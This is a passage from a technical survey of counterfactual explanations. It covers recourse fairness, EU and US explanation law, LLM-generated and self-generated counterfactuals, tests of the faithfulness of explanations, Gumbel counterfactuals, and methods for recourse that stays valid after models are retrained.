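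*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the explanations themselves are fair. In its example, two people with comparable finances are both refused a loan. One is told that a $10,000 salary increase would be enough, while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve his credit score. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people get similar counterfactuals. *Group fairness* requires that recourse be about equally attainable across groups defined by traits such as race or gender. These requirements can conflict, and what the paper calls *hybrid fairness* tries to satisfy both.

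To measure fairness, Ezzeddine and colleagues adapt two criteria from an auditing framework called FACTS. *Equal effectiveness* means that the same proportion of each group can achieve recourse, and *equal choice of recourse* means that each group has the same number of working options. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and rewards the program for meeting these criteria and for keeping the counterfactuals plausible, actionable and close to the original inputs. They report that the method achieved individual and group fairness on three benchmark datasets while preserving proximity and plausibility.

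They also cite a finding that small changes to the data can make recourse take up to 20 times as much effort for marginalised groups. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a single run of a search.

Equal explanations don't remove inequality in the model or the world, though. A bank could satisfy individual fairness by telling both applicants to wait 2.4 years, but the first would then wait six months longer than she needed to, and the second would gain nothing. To help the second applicant, someone would have to change the bank's model, the employers' pay policies or the support she gets. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite work showing that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness, so it seems safer to measure how much more recourse demands of some applicants than others before applying a method that evens out the advice.

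### Whether the law requires counterfactuals

Neither the EU rules on automated decisions nor the US rules on credit refusals require a counterfactual. EU case law comes closest, because under it a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied information suggesting that her credit was good. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

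The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, which largely settles the dispute under way when Wachter and colleagues wrote their 2017 paper. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

According to the judgment, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. "You would have been approved with an income of $75,000" seems to fit that description. But the wording leaves the court free to accept other kinds of explanation.

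The judgment also doesn't require the changes to be ones the customer can make, so an explanation could satisfy the Court of Justice of the European Union without including any of the actions in the tables above. According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A counterfactual that changed the customer's age or sex could serve that purpose well, though it would be useless as advice.

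Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming that their scoring method is a trade secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that a company must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention counterfactuals. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Since the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 probably matters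 most where an employee makes the final decision. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that the Act treats systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

Article 86 still has its original application date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then, because neither the Act nor the Omnibus addresses the question.

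Even after that date, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. A bank that keeps its present scoring system could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years. The GDPR right may change too, because a separate proposal to amend that regulation was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, a law firm's briefing (Kowalski, 2026).

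In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. These reasons identify problems but not how large a change would solve them. The refused applicant might learn that her income is too low and her time in the job too short, but not that a raise of $35,000 would be enough or that a new job at the same salary would not.

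## Counterfactuals for text and language models

A search on the loan model can raise the applicant's income by a dollar and check how the score changes. If the bank gave a language model her letter instead, the search couldn't change the text in such small steps. There is no word halfway between "missed" and "paid", and a gradient step on the numbers that represent a word inside the model usually produces numbers that represent no word. Trying every edit is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million versions with one word replaced and about 475 billion with two.

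It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Counted in words, "the service was not good" has a closeness of 0.8 to "the service was good", while "staff treated us well" has a closeness of 0. The paper also compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent meaning. This comparison can identify a paraphrase, but it may also rate two contradictory sentences as similar because they share a topic.

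An edit can change the meaning of a text or only the model's output. If someone replaces "terrible" with "great" in a film review, the classifier should change its label. If the label changes when "film" becomes "movie", the classifier has made a mistake and the edited review is an adversarial example. A search for edits that change the label would return both as valid counterfactuals. Contrast sets, which are collections of slightly edited test cases, avoid this problem because people write the edits and supply the correct labels.

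### From filling blanks to revising drafts

MiCE, published in 2021, uses a text generator trained to fill blanks in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out the words that most affect the classifier's output, has the generator fill them in for a different label, and runs the classifier on the results. If the classifier assigns the new label to any of them, MiCE tries again with fewer blanks, and otherwise with more. This finds small, fluent edits, but it needs the classifier's gradients and a generator trained for the task.

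Polyjuice, from the same year, generates edits without using the classifier. It is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences so that a user can choose the type of edit, such as a negation or a change of quantity, and where it goes. Because the edits aren't aimed at changing the label, the user has to run the classifier on many of them and keep the interesting ones. This suits someone exploring what affects a classifier's output better than someone who wants to reverse one decision.

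Newer language models can write such edits from a plain request, with no special training, but a single attempt often fails. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, therefore put the language model in a loop with the classifier. Their method, iFlip, works like this:

```
draft ← generator(text, label, target)
repeat up to K times
    if classifier(draft) = target, return draft
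    feedback ← what was wrong with the draft
    draft ← generator(text, draft, label, target, feedback)
if classifier(draft) = target, return draft
return "nothing found"
```

Suppose the review is "The film was terrible and I would not see it again", and the target label is "positive". The first draft might change only "terrible" to "great". If the classifier still labels the review negative, the generator gets the draft back with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of the words that most influenced the label according to a method such as SHAP, or the generator's own criticism, such as that the second half of the sentence is still negative. The next draft might read "The film was great and I would see it again". If the classifier now labels it positive, the loop stops.

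Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three other methods that use language models. CGG's prompt lists the most important words, FIZLE's prompt simply requests a minimal edit, and Causal What-Ifs revises its drafts without outside feedback. The classifier was BERT, a much smaller language model. The table gives the share of edits that changed BERT's label when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, with the average embedding similarity to the original text in brackets. In the last column, BERT classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and the methods edit the second sentence.

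| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 89% (0.87) | 53% (0.69) | 27% (0.94) |
| FIZLE | 92% (0.87) | 42% (0.71) | 53% (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% (0.79) | 64% (0.46) | 42% (0.90) |
| iFlip, written criticism | 100% (0.90) | 90% (0.53) | 68% (0.86) |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% (0.90) | 98% (0.46) | 60% (0.93) |

Film reviews are easy to turn into counterfactuals because only a few words express the opinion. Turning a sports story into a business story means rewriting much of it, so similarity is low in the middle column.

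iFlip's gains seem to come mostly from trying again, checking each draft and stopping at the first success, rather than from the feedback itself. With OLMo2-7B, the smallest generator, iFlip changed 74% of the news labels without any feedback, while none of the other three methods got above 51%. Feedback naming the most important words according to SHAP raised this to 80%, but naming random words raised it to 79%. When Wang and colleagues removed the stopping rule, the success rate fell because later revisions spoiled drafts that had already worked.

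Three people also rated 10 news examples and were much more satisfied with iFlip's edits than with CGG's or FIZLE's, but a study that small is only weak evidence.

A successful edit shows that BERT labels two texts differently, but not which of the changed words caused the different label. As with the autoencoders in the loan example, half of the generator's changes may have no effect on the model's output.

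### When a model edits its own input

iFlip uses one model to write the edits and another to classify them. Someone using a chatbot is more likely to ask the model itself what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such self-generated counterfactuals are valid and how close they come to the smallest change that works.

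Nobody can search all possible texts for the closest counterfactual, so Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions built from tables. One table described houses by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 1,600 combinations, and each model had to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. Two other tables covered income and heart disease. The researchers ran each model on every combination to find its exact decision boundary. They then asked the model to change each description enough to reverse its prediction, and tested the changed description in a new conversation so that the first answer couldn't influence the second.

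The distance between the original input and a counterfactual is the average change across the four features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. Adding one bedroom, on a scale from 1 to 5, is a change of a quarter of the range, so the distance is about 0.06 if the other three features stay the same. The *excess distance* is the distance from the original to the model's counterfactual minus the distance from the original to the closest valid counterfactual.

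With a plain request, the reasoning model o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but the average excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it often chose the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. Such a counterfactual is about as uninformative as telling the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of a million dollars.

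When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made the opposite mistake and usually changed the input too little to cross the decision boundary. Average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36% on the income table. The valid counterfactuals were very close to the minimum change, but the models found the closest counterfactual only 15% of the time.

In 30 reasoning transcripts from one reasoning model, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. The model treated the boundary as belonging to some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. As they point out, standard training never rewards a model for predicting its answers in a separate conversation. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, because 91% of the invalid counterfactuals from one model stayed invalid under all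 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since the reasoning models almost always picked the closest of four houses.

Kalyvas and colleagues reach a more favourable result on real text. They had ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews and sentence pairs and then edit the texts to reverse their own answers. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from greater general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. The tasks also differ. A model can make a review positive by replacing "terrible" with "great" without information about its own behaviour, but it needs that information to find the exact floor area at which its own answer changes.

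Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. This share was also higher for larger models. Prompting the models to identify the key evidence before editing raised the share, but fewer edits changed the answer, so the explanations looked better to people but described the model less well. If a model judges reviews by the director's name, the most accurate explanation is an edit that changes the name, but it scores zero because people would not mark the name as evidence.

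These studies test whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Even a valid, minimal counterfactual wouldn't show that the model had inspected its own computation, because the model could have learned from examples how similar models tend to answer.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Language models usually explain their answers by giving reasons in ordinary sentences. We can test such an explanation by checking whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to altered inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. A person sees an input, the model's answer and its explanation, then either predicts the answer to a new input or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information. An explanation is *precise* if those predictions match the model's actual answers, and *general* if it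 allows predictions about a wide range of inputs.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins can swim and explains that all aquatic animals can. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish can swim too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was imprecise, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Similarly, if the bank gave the missed payment as its only reason for refusal, the applicant would wrongly predict that the bank would approve the application without the missed payment.

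The test is harder to apply to longer text outputs, because no explanation lets a reader predict a summary word for word. Testing an agent that acts over many turns requires varying a whole scenario.

A good prediction may owe nothing to the explanation, since the reader might have guessed the answer anyway. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore have people and language models make predictions both without and with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the same comparison into a score:

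(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% scores 0.2. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted each model's answers on altered inputs, which were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37.

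Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were nevertheless so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it steered the car into the men.

The explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A weaker reading also seems possible. A model that tends to write about age when it discusses heart disease may also tend to give weight to age, which would make its explanation informative even if the model did not inspect its own workings.

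*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but harmed strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The two studies' results may differ because of the questions used. A model that classifies a patient from eight features has only a few possible reasons for its answer, but almost anything in a long prompt could have caused an odd reply.

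The choice of predictor also affects the result. A strong predictor may work out the correct answer instead of the answer the model would give, so it mispredicts whenever the model being explained is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prompt that warns the predictor against this and tells it to focus on what the model seems to understand.

An explanation can also help readers predict a model's answers and still be false. Suppose a model favours older job applicants but its explanations cite experience. Since age and experience usually go together, a reader who trusts the explanation will usually predict the next answer correctly. Finding the error requires testing the model on an older applicant without experience.

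### Changing one fact in the prompt

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, look for such errors by changing one concept at a time. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chooses the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swap only the genders, it chooses the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations mention age, skills and character, but never gender.

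To do this for many questions, they have a second language model list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them removed or replaced. They then compare two numbers for each concept:

- The *causal effect* is the change in the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the distribution stays the same and grows as the two distributions separate. For the nurses it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.
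- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. For gender it is 0.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that these numbers are correlated across the concepts in a question. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each version and used a statistical model that pools similar concepts to reduce noise.

On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, the average correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this ranking means little, and the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the situation. But when Matton and colleagues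 removed the men's wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. They had apparently declined because the question mentioned wealth, which their explanations left out.

The correlations were lower on medical exam questions, at 0.30 to 0.50. For one patient, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on any model.

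Changing one concept at a time runs into the problem of the two assassins. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing one won't change the diagnosis, so an explanation that correctly cites both will look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are a problem and suggest changing several together. Mayne and colleagues (2026) object that such edits can also produce medically inconsistent patients, so they use real records instead. Real records rarely separate age from experience, while an artificial edit can, so the two approaches suit different purposes.

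When a model's answer changes with the candidates' gender and none of its explanations mention gender, the explanations leave out a real influence. But even explanations that always mention gender might not fully describe how the model uses it, because the test only compares which concepts affect the answer with which ones the explanations cite.

### Replaying the same random choices

Matton and colleagues needed 50 answers to each question because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Comparing averages shows how an edit changes the model's answers in general, but not what one particular answer would have been. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work that out by keeping the random choices fixed while they alter the model. A counterfactual in this sense is an output, the text that the altered model would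 have produced with the same randomness.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. One way to pick the next word at random is to add separate noise to each logit and take the word with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, each word is picked with exactly the probability the model gives it.

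Take the sentence "The Louvre is in the city of", with only three possible continuations. Suppose the original logits are 3 for Paris, 1 for Rome and 0.5 for London, and that someone edits the model so that it places the Louvre in Rome, which swaps the first two logits. The probability of "Rome" rises from 11% to 82%. Here are two draws of the noise, with all numbers in the order Paris, Rome, London:

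| Noise | Original totals | Word | Edited totals | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 | 3.2, 1.5, 0.2 | Paris | 1.2, 3.5, 0.2 | Rome |
| 2.6, 0.1, 0.4 | 5.6, 1.1, 0.9 | Paris | 3.6, 3.1, 0.9 | Paris |

The edit changes the sentence with the first draw but not with the second, where the noise favours "Paris" so strongly that the edited model writes it instead of its usual "Rome".

The noise behind an existing text is unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample it from the values that would have produced exactly that text, then run the altered model with it. These are the same three steps as in causal recourse, with the noise as the unobserved factor.

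They used the method to look for side effects of common ways of altering a model. For example, they used MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights, to move the Louvre to Rome in GPT2-XL. The edit still altered 10 to 15% of the text in sentences that began like random Wikipedia articles, where it should have changed nothing. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 55% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome and 45% kept it in Paris. Some also changed other facts. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Some of these changes may follow from the new location rather than from damage caused by the edit, because each word depends on the earlier ones, and a pope is a more likely founder once the text has placed the museum in Rome.

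Only this test changes the model's internals, so it can show how a particular internal change affects the output. It doesn't explain how the unaltered model arrived at its words. The counterfactuals also depend on an assumption about how the random choice works, which no experiment on outputs can check.

A program could instead divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the words according to their probabilities and draw one random number. Suppose Paris comes first on the interval and the number is 0.15. The original model then writes "Paris". The edited model gives Paris only the first 11% of the interval, so it writes the next word, which is "Rome" if the order is Paris, Rome, London and "London" if the order is Paris, London, Rome. The counterfactual therefore depends on an arbitrary order, even though the probabilities are the same. Gumbel noise avoids this dependence, and Ravfogel and colleagues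 prove that it is the only choice if each word gets its own independent noise from the same distribution. They take that condition from an old model of human decision-making, and they accept that other mechanisms could give different counterfactuals.

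## Explanations that survive changes in the model or the data

The refused applicant's closest counterfactual was 2.8 more years in her job, which brings her score to exactly 0. Suppose she waits that long, but the bank meanwhile retrains its model on newer data, which changes the constant in the formula from −3 to −3.3. Her score is now −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. She would have had to wait 3.4 years, about 21% longer, to be approved under the new model.

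This is a failure of explanation robustness rather than model robustness, and any counterfactual exactly on the boundary is exposed to it.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey, distinguish four things that can go wrong:

| What differs | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| The model changes | Retraining moves the constant to −3.3 |
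| Several models are equally good (model multiplicity) | Another model, just as accurate, refuses her at 4.8 years |
| The person carries out the advice imprecisely | She leaves her job a month early |
| The input is slightly different | Someone earning $200 less gets completely different advice |

Most of the reviewed methods deal with changes to the model. New data usually causes these changes, but a bank may also have to retrain its model because customers ask it to delete their records.

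A bank could avoid the problem by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice within, say, four years. It would then lend to some people whom the new model scores slightly below the threshold, such as the applicant, whose approval probability is now 0.43 instead of the required 0.5. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) warn in *RobustX* that a bank whose advice fails may be liable for inconsistent statements to its customers. A bank that won't make the promise needs to build a margin into its advice.

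### Preparing for the worst retrained model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which searches for a counterfactual that would do well under the least favourable model the bank might plausibly adopt:

min over x″, max over δ in Δ: loss(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ · cost(x, x″)

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change to them, and Δ for the set of changes to guard against. The loss falls as the changed model becomes surer of approval, and λ now multiplies the cost. Δ can limit each weight separately or limit the overall size of the change. ROAR alternates between the two halves of the problem:

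1. Start at the factual input.
2. Find the change in Δ that gives the current x″ the highest loss.
3. Keep that changed model fixed and move x″ one gradient step towards a lower total of loss and cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective settles.

Suppose each of the four numbers in the loan formula could be off by up to 5%. The least favourable model is then 0.038 × income + 0.475 × years in job − 1.05 × missed payments − 3.15. Under this model, the applicant's score is −0.40 after 2.8 more years in her job, and she needs 3.6 more years in total to reach 0. In this simple case the least favourable model is the same for every applicant, so ROAR only has to search against one formula. If Δ limits the overall size of the change, the least favourable model depends on x″, and step 2 has to find it again whenever x″ changes.

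ROAR weighs the loss against the cost, so its answer may still fail under the worst model. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation around the applicant, which may be inaccurate. Step 2 can also miss the worst model. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that gradient methods find only a local maximum there.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on models retrained with corrected data, data from a later period and data from another place. They report that its counterfactuals were much more robust than those from standard methods, without requiring substantially larger changes to the input. They also prove an upper bound on how much larger the changes can be, but it is very loose. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is about 1.2 times the largest distance between any two points in the data.

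Later methods change different parts of this scheme. Robust Bayesian Recourse (RBR) models shifts in the data instead of in the model's weights. *RoCourseNet* (2022) looks for the worst shift in the training data and works out what model the bank would learn from it. It trains the predictive model and the recourse generator together, so a bank would have to replace its existing model to use this method. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's formulation and aims to solve it optimally.

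### Proving that small changes can't undo the advice

Interval bounds can show whether a given counterfactual survives every change in Δ. Each weight becomes an interval, such as 0.475 to 0.525 for years in the job, and the counterfactual survives if the lowest possible score is still at least 0. For the loan model, one calculation shows that the score after 3.7 more years lies between 0.03 and 0.87, so no change of up to 5% can bring back the refusal.

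In a neural network, one could calculate an interval for each unit and pass it on to the next layer, but these intervals soon become too wide. Suppose a hidden unit's output h lies between 1 and 3, and the next layer copies it into two units whose difference is the score. The true score is always h − h = 0. Treating the two copies as independent gives an interval of −2 to 2, because it allows one copy to be 1 while the other is 3.

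An integer programming solver keeps track of such links. In a network of ReLU units, a hidden unit's output h is never negative, so a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 contributes between 0.4h and 0.6h, and both limits are linear in h. Each unit has a binary variable that records whether it is on or off. The solver minimises the score over all permitted weights. If the minimum is at least 0, this proves that the counterfactual is robust. If not, the method described in the survey by Jiang and colleagues looks for a counterfactual with a higher score under the original model and tests again.

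RobustX, a software library with nine methods for robust counterfactuals, includes this test. Its developers ran it on a small neural network, with 102 inputs to explain and a weight-change limit of 0.005:

| Method | Average distance | Share proved robust | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE, closest counterfactual | 2.95 | 0% | 3 |
| MCER, repeated testing as above | 4.84 | 65% | 138 |
| PROPLACE | 6.02 | 100% | 13 |
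| RNCE | 6.03 | 100% | 4 |
| STCE | 7.30 | 100% | 40 |

Even with such tiny changes allowed, none of the closest counterfactuals passed. Full robustness required about twice the distance, a much larger increase than the 21% in the loan example.

The proof applies only to changes within the chosen limit, and weights are an awkward measure of how much a network has changed, because two networks with very different weights can make the same decisions. Some methods therefore drop the limit and use the model's scores around the counterfactual, on the assumption that retraining is less likely to reverse a decision where the scores are high and vary little. High scores alone are enough for some kinds of robustness in linear models, but in a neural network the score may drop sharply just beyond the counterfactual.

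### Agreement among several models

*Model multiplicity* is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but decide some cases differently. Vidal and Ferry see an opportunity in this, because an organisation can choose among accurate models for other qualities, such as simplicity. For someone following advice, it means that her result may depend on which of these models the bank happens to use. Suppose the bank has three:

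| Model | Score | Extra years the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 × income + 0.5 × years − missed payments − 3 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.06 × income + 0.3 × years − missed payments − 3.2 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.03 × income + 0.6 × years − missed payments − 2.8 | 2.3 |

All three models refuse her today. If she waits 2.8 years, A and C would accept her, but her score under B would still be −0.36. The closest counterfactuals that all three accept are at an L1 distance of 1.33 instead of 0.93. For example, she could wait four years, or wait two years and earn $10,000 more.

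For ReLU networks, a solver can find such a counterfactual once the models are joined into one large network that outputs the lowest of their scores. The joint network can compute this minimum because min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0), and the last term is a ReLU unit. A counterfactual for the joint network is then valid for every model in it. Jiang and colleagues report a proof that the problem is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow as the number of models grows.

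The models may also disagree about whether to refuse her. One method groups models that make the same decision and whose counterfactuals work on every model in the group, then uses the largest group it finds. That group's decision may differ from the one most of the models make.

### Optimising over a distribution of models

Two methods from 2026 replace a fixed list of models with a distribution. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents CROCE, which trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and records the average approval probability for each training case. A normalizing flow then learns how dense the data are at each level of this average. To explain a decision, CROCE looks for a nearby point that is typical of cases whose average is at least a user-chosen threshold γ.

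The paper sometimes describes γ as the share of models that must agree, but the method uses the models' average probability, which can be very different. For example, if 40% of the models give approval a probability of 1 and the other 60% give it just under 0.5, the average is about 0.7 even though most of the models predict refusal.

In practice, CROCE does much better than this worst case. The results below are for HELOC, a credit dataset. "Still valid" is the average share of 30 other models, each trained on a different sample, that give the desired decision.

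| Method | Neural network: L1 distance | Still valid | Logistic regression: L1 distance | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF, realistic but not robust | 1.79 | 0.65 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| RobX, mild setting | 1.39 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| RobX, strict setting | 3.35 | 0.97 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 0.79 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 3.38 | 1.00 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 1.00 |

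RobX uses the scores around a counterfactual, as described above, and CROCE matches RobX's strict setting with counterfactuals closer to the original input. BetaRCE tests each candidate on a sample of models, and Kostrzewa and colleagues set it to aim for 90% validity. It reached only 79% on the neural network because its estimate holds for the kind of retraining it samples, and the test models differed more than those samples. CROCE depends on its ensemble in the same way. All the test models were trained on data from the same population, so the results don't show whether the counterfactuals would stay valid after a recession.

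*AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) trains a generator once and then produces each counterfactual in about a thousandth of a second. The training rewards a high average log-probability of the desired decision across a distribution of models and penalises distance from the factual input. The AVCG-B version creates this distribution by randomly switching off parts of a neural network. The AVCG-R version keeps only the variants whose error on held-out data is within ε of the best, a group known as a Rashomon set.

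Duell and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on five newly trained networks for each of four datasets. Those from AVCG-B were valid on every network. Those from AVCG-R were too, except at one setting on the heart disease dataset, where they scored 0.996 for validity. On a dataset of spam emails, three earlier methods that also account for uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.77.

The main results don't include the distance between the counterfactuals and the factual inputs, so they don't show how much people would have to change to follow AVCG's advice. On the income data, repeated runs for the same person produced almost identical counterfactuals, and slightly changing the input made no measurable difference. This could mean that the generator gives nearly everyone the same safely approved profile. Such advice would remain valid after almost any retraining, but it would hardly be specific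 to the individual.

The paper also calculates the risk of failure for a counterfactual with an average probability of 0.95 and a variance between models of 0.002. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 0.002/0.45², or about 1%, of the models can give it a probability of 0.5 or below. The calculation assumes the bank's next model comes from the same distribution, which nobody can check in advance.

### What would make the model confident

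A set of models also provides a measure of uncertainty. CLUE, a method that Antorán and colleagues published in 2021, explains that uncertainty by searching for a small, realistic change to the input that would make an uncertain model confident. CLUE needs a model that provides a measure of uncertainty, so Ahmed and colleagues ran it on a network that averages predictions over up to 20 sets of weights.

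After the applicant has waited 2.8 years, her approval probability averaged over models A, B and C is 0.49, which is close to maximum uncertainty. It would be 0.21 with 2.8 fewer years in the job and 0.77 with 2.8 more. The refusal would be slightly more certain than the approval, so if only her years in the job could change, CLUE would tend to suggest *fewer* years.

That would make no sense as advice, but CLUE is meant to show where the uncertainty comes from. Here a loan officer would learn from it that the applicant's time in the job falls in a range where the models' predictions are too uncertain to settle the case, which is a good reason for a person to review it.

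### Leaving room for imprecise execution

An applicant can't control her income or leaving date exactly. Suppose her final income and time in the job vary around the plan with standard deviations of $2,000 and 0.25 years. If the two are independent and normally distributed, her score has a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.125²), or about 0.15. Under these assumptions, advice that aims exactly at the boundary fails half the time.

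The share of such near misses that lose the desired decision is the *invalidation rate*. The PROBE method lets the user choose this rate and adds a term to the search objective to keep to it. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, a formula gives the required margin. If the applicant accepts a 35% risk, she needs a score of 0.06, which takes 2.9 years. Reducing the risk to 5% raises the required score to 0.24, which takes 3.3 years. A more cautious approach requires the desired decision for every deviation up to a given size.

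This margin may not protect her from retraining. With a score of 0.24, she would still be refused if the constant fell by 0.3. In a linear model, a slip in execution lowers her score by the size of the slip times the feature's weight, while a change in a weight lowers it by the size of the change times her own feature value. Two people may therefore need the same margin for imprecise execution but very different margins for a retrained model.

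### A test on shifted credit data

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven robust methods in their benchmark, Recourse Bench. They generated counterfactuals for a model trained on the German credit dataset and checked them on a second model trained on the South German credit dataset, which stood in for the future. The results for neural networks were:

| Method | Main concern | Valid on the current model | Valid on both models | Share of valid ones that survived |
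|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | changed model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| RBR | shifted data | 1.00 | 0.76 | 76% |
| CVAS | shifted boundary | 0.92 | 0.70 | 76% |
| ROAR | changed model | 0.90 | 0.68 | 76% |
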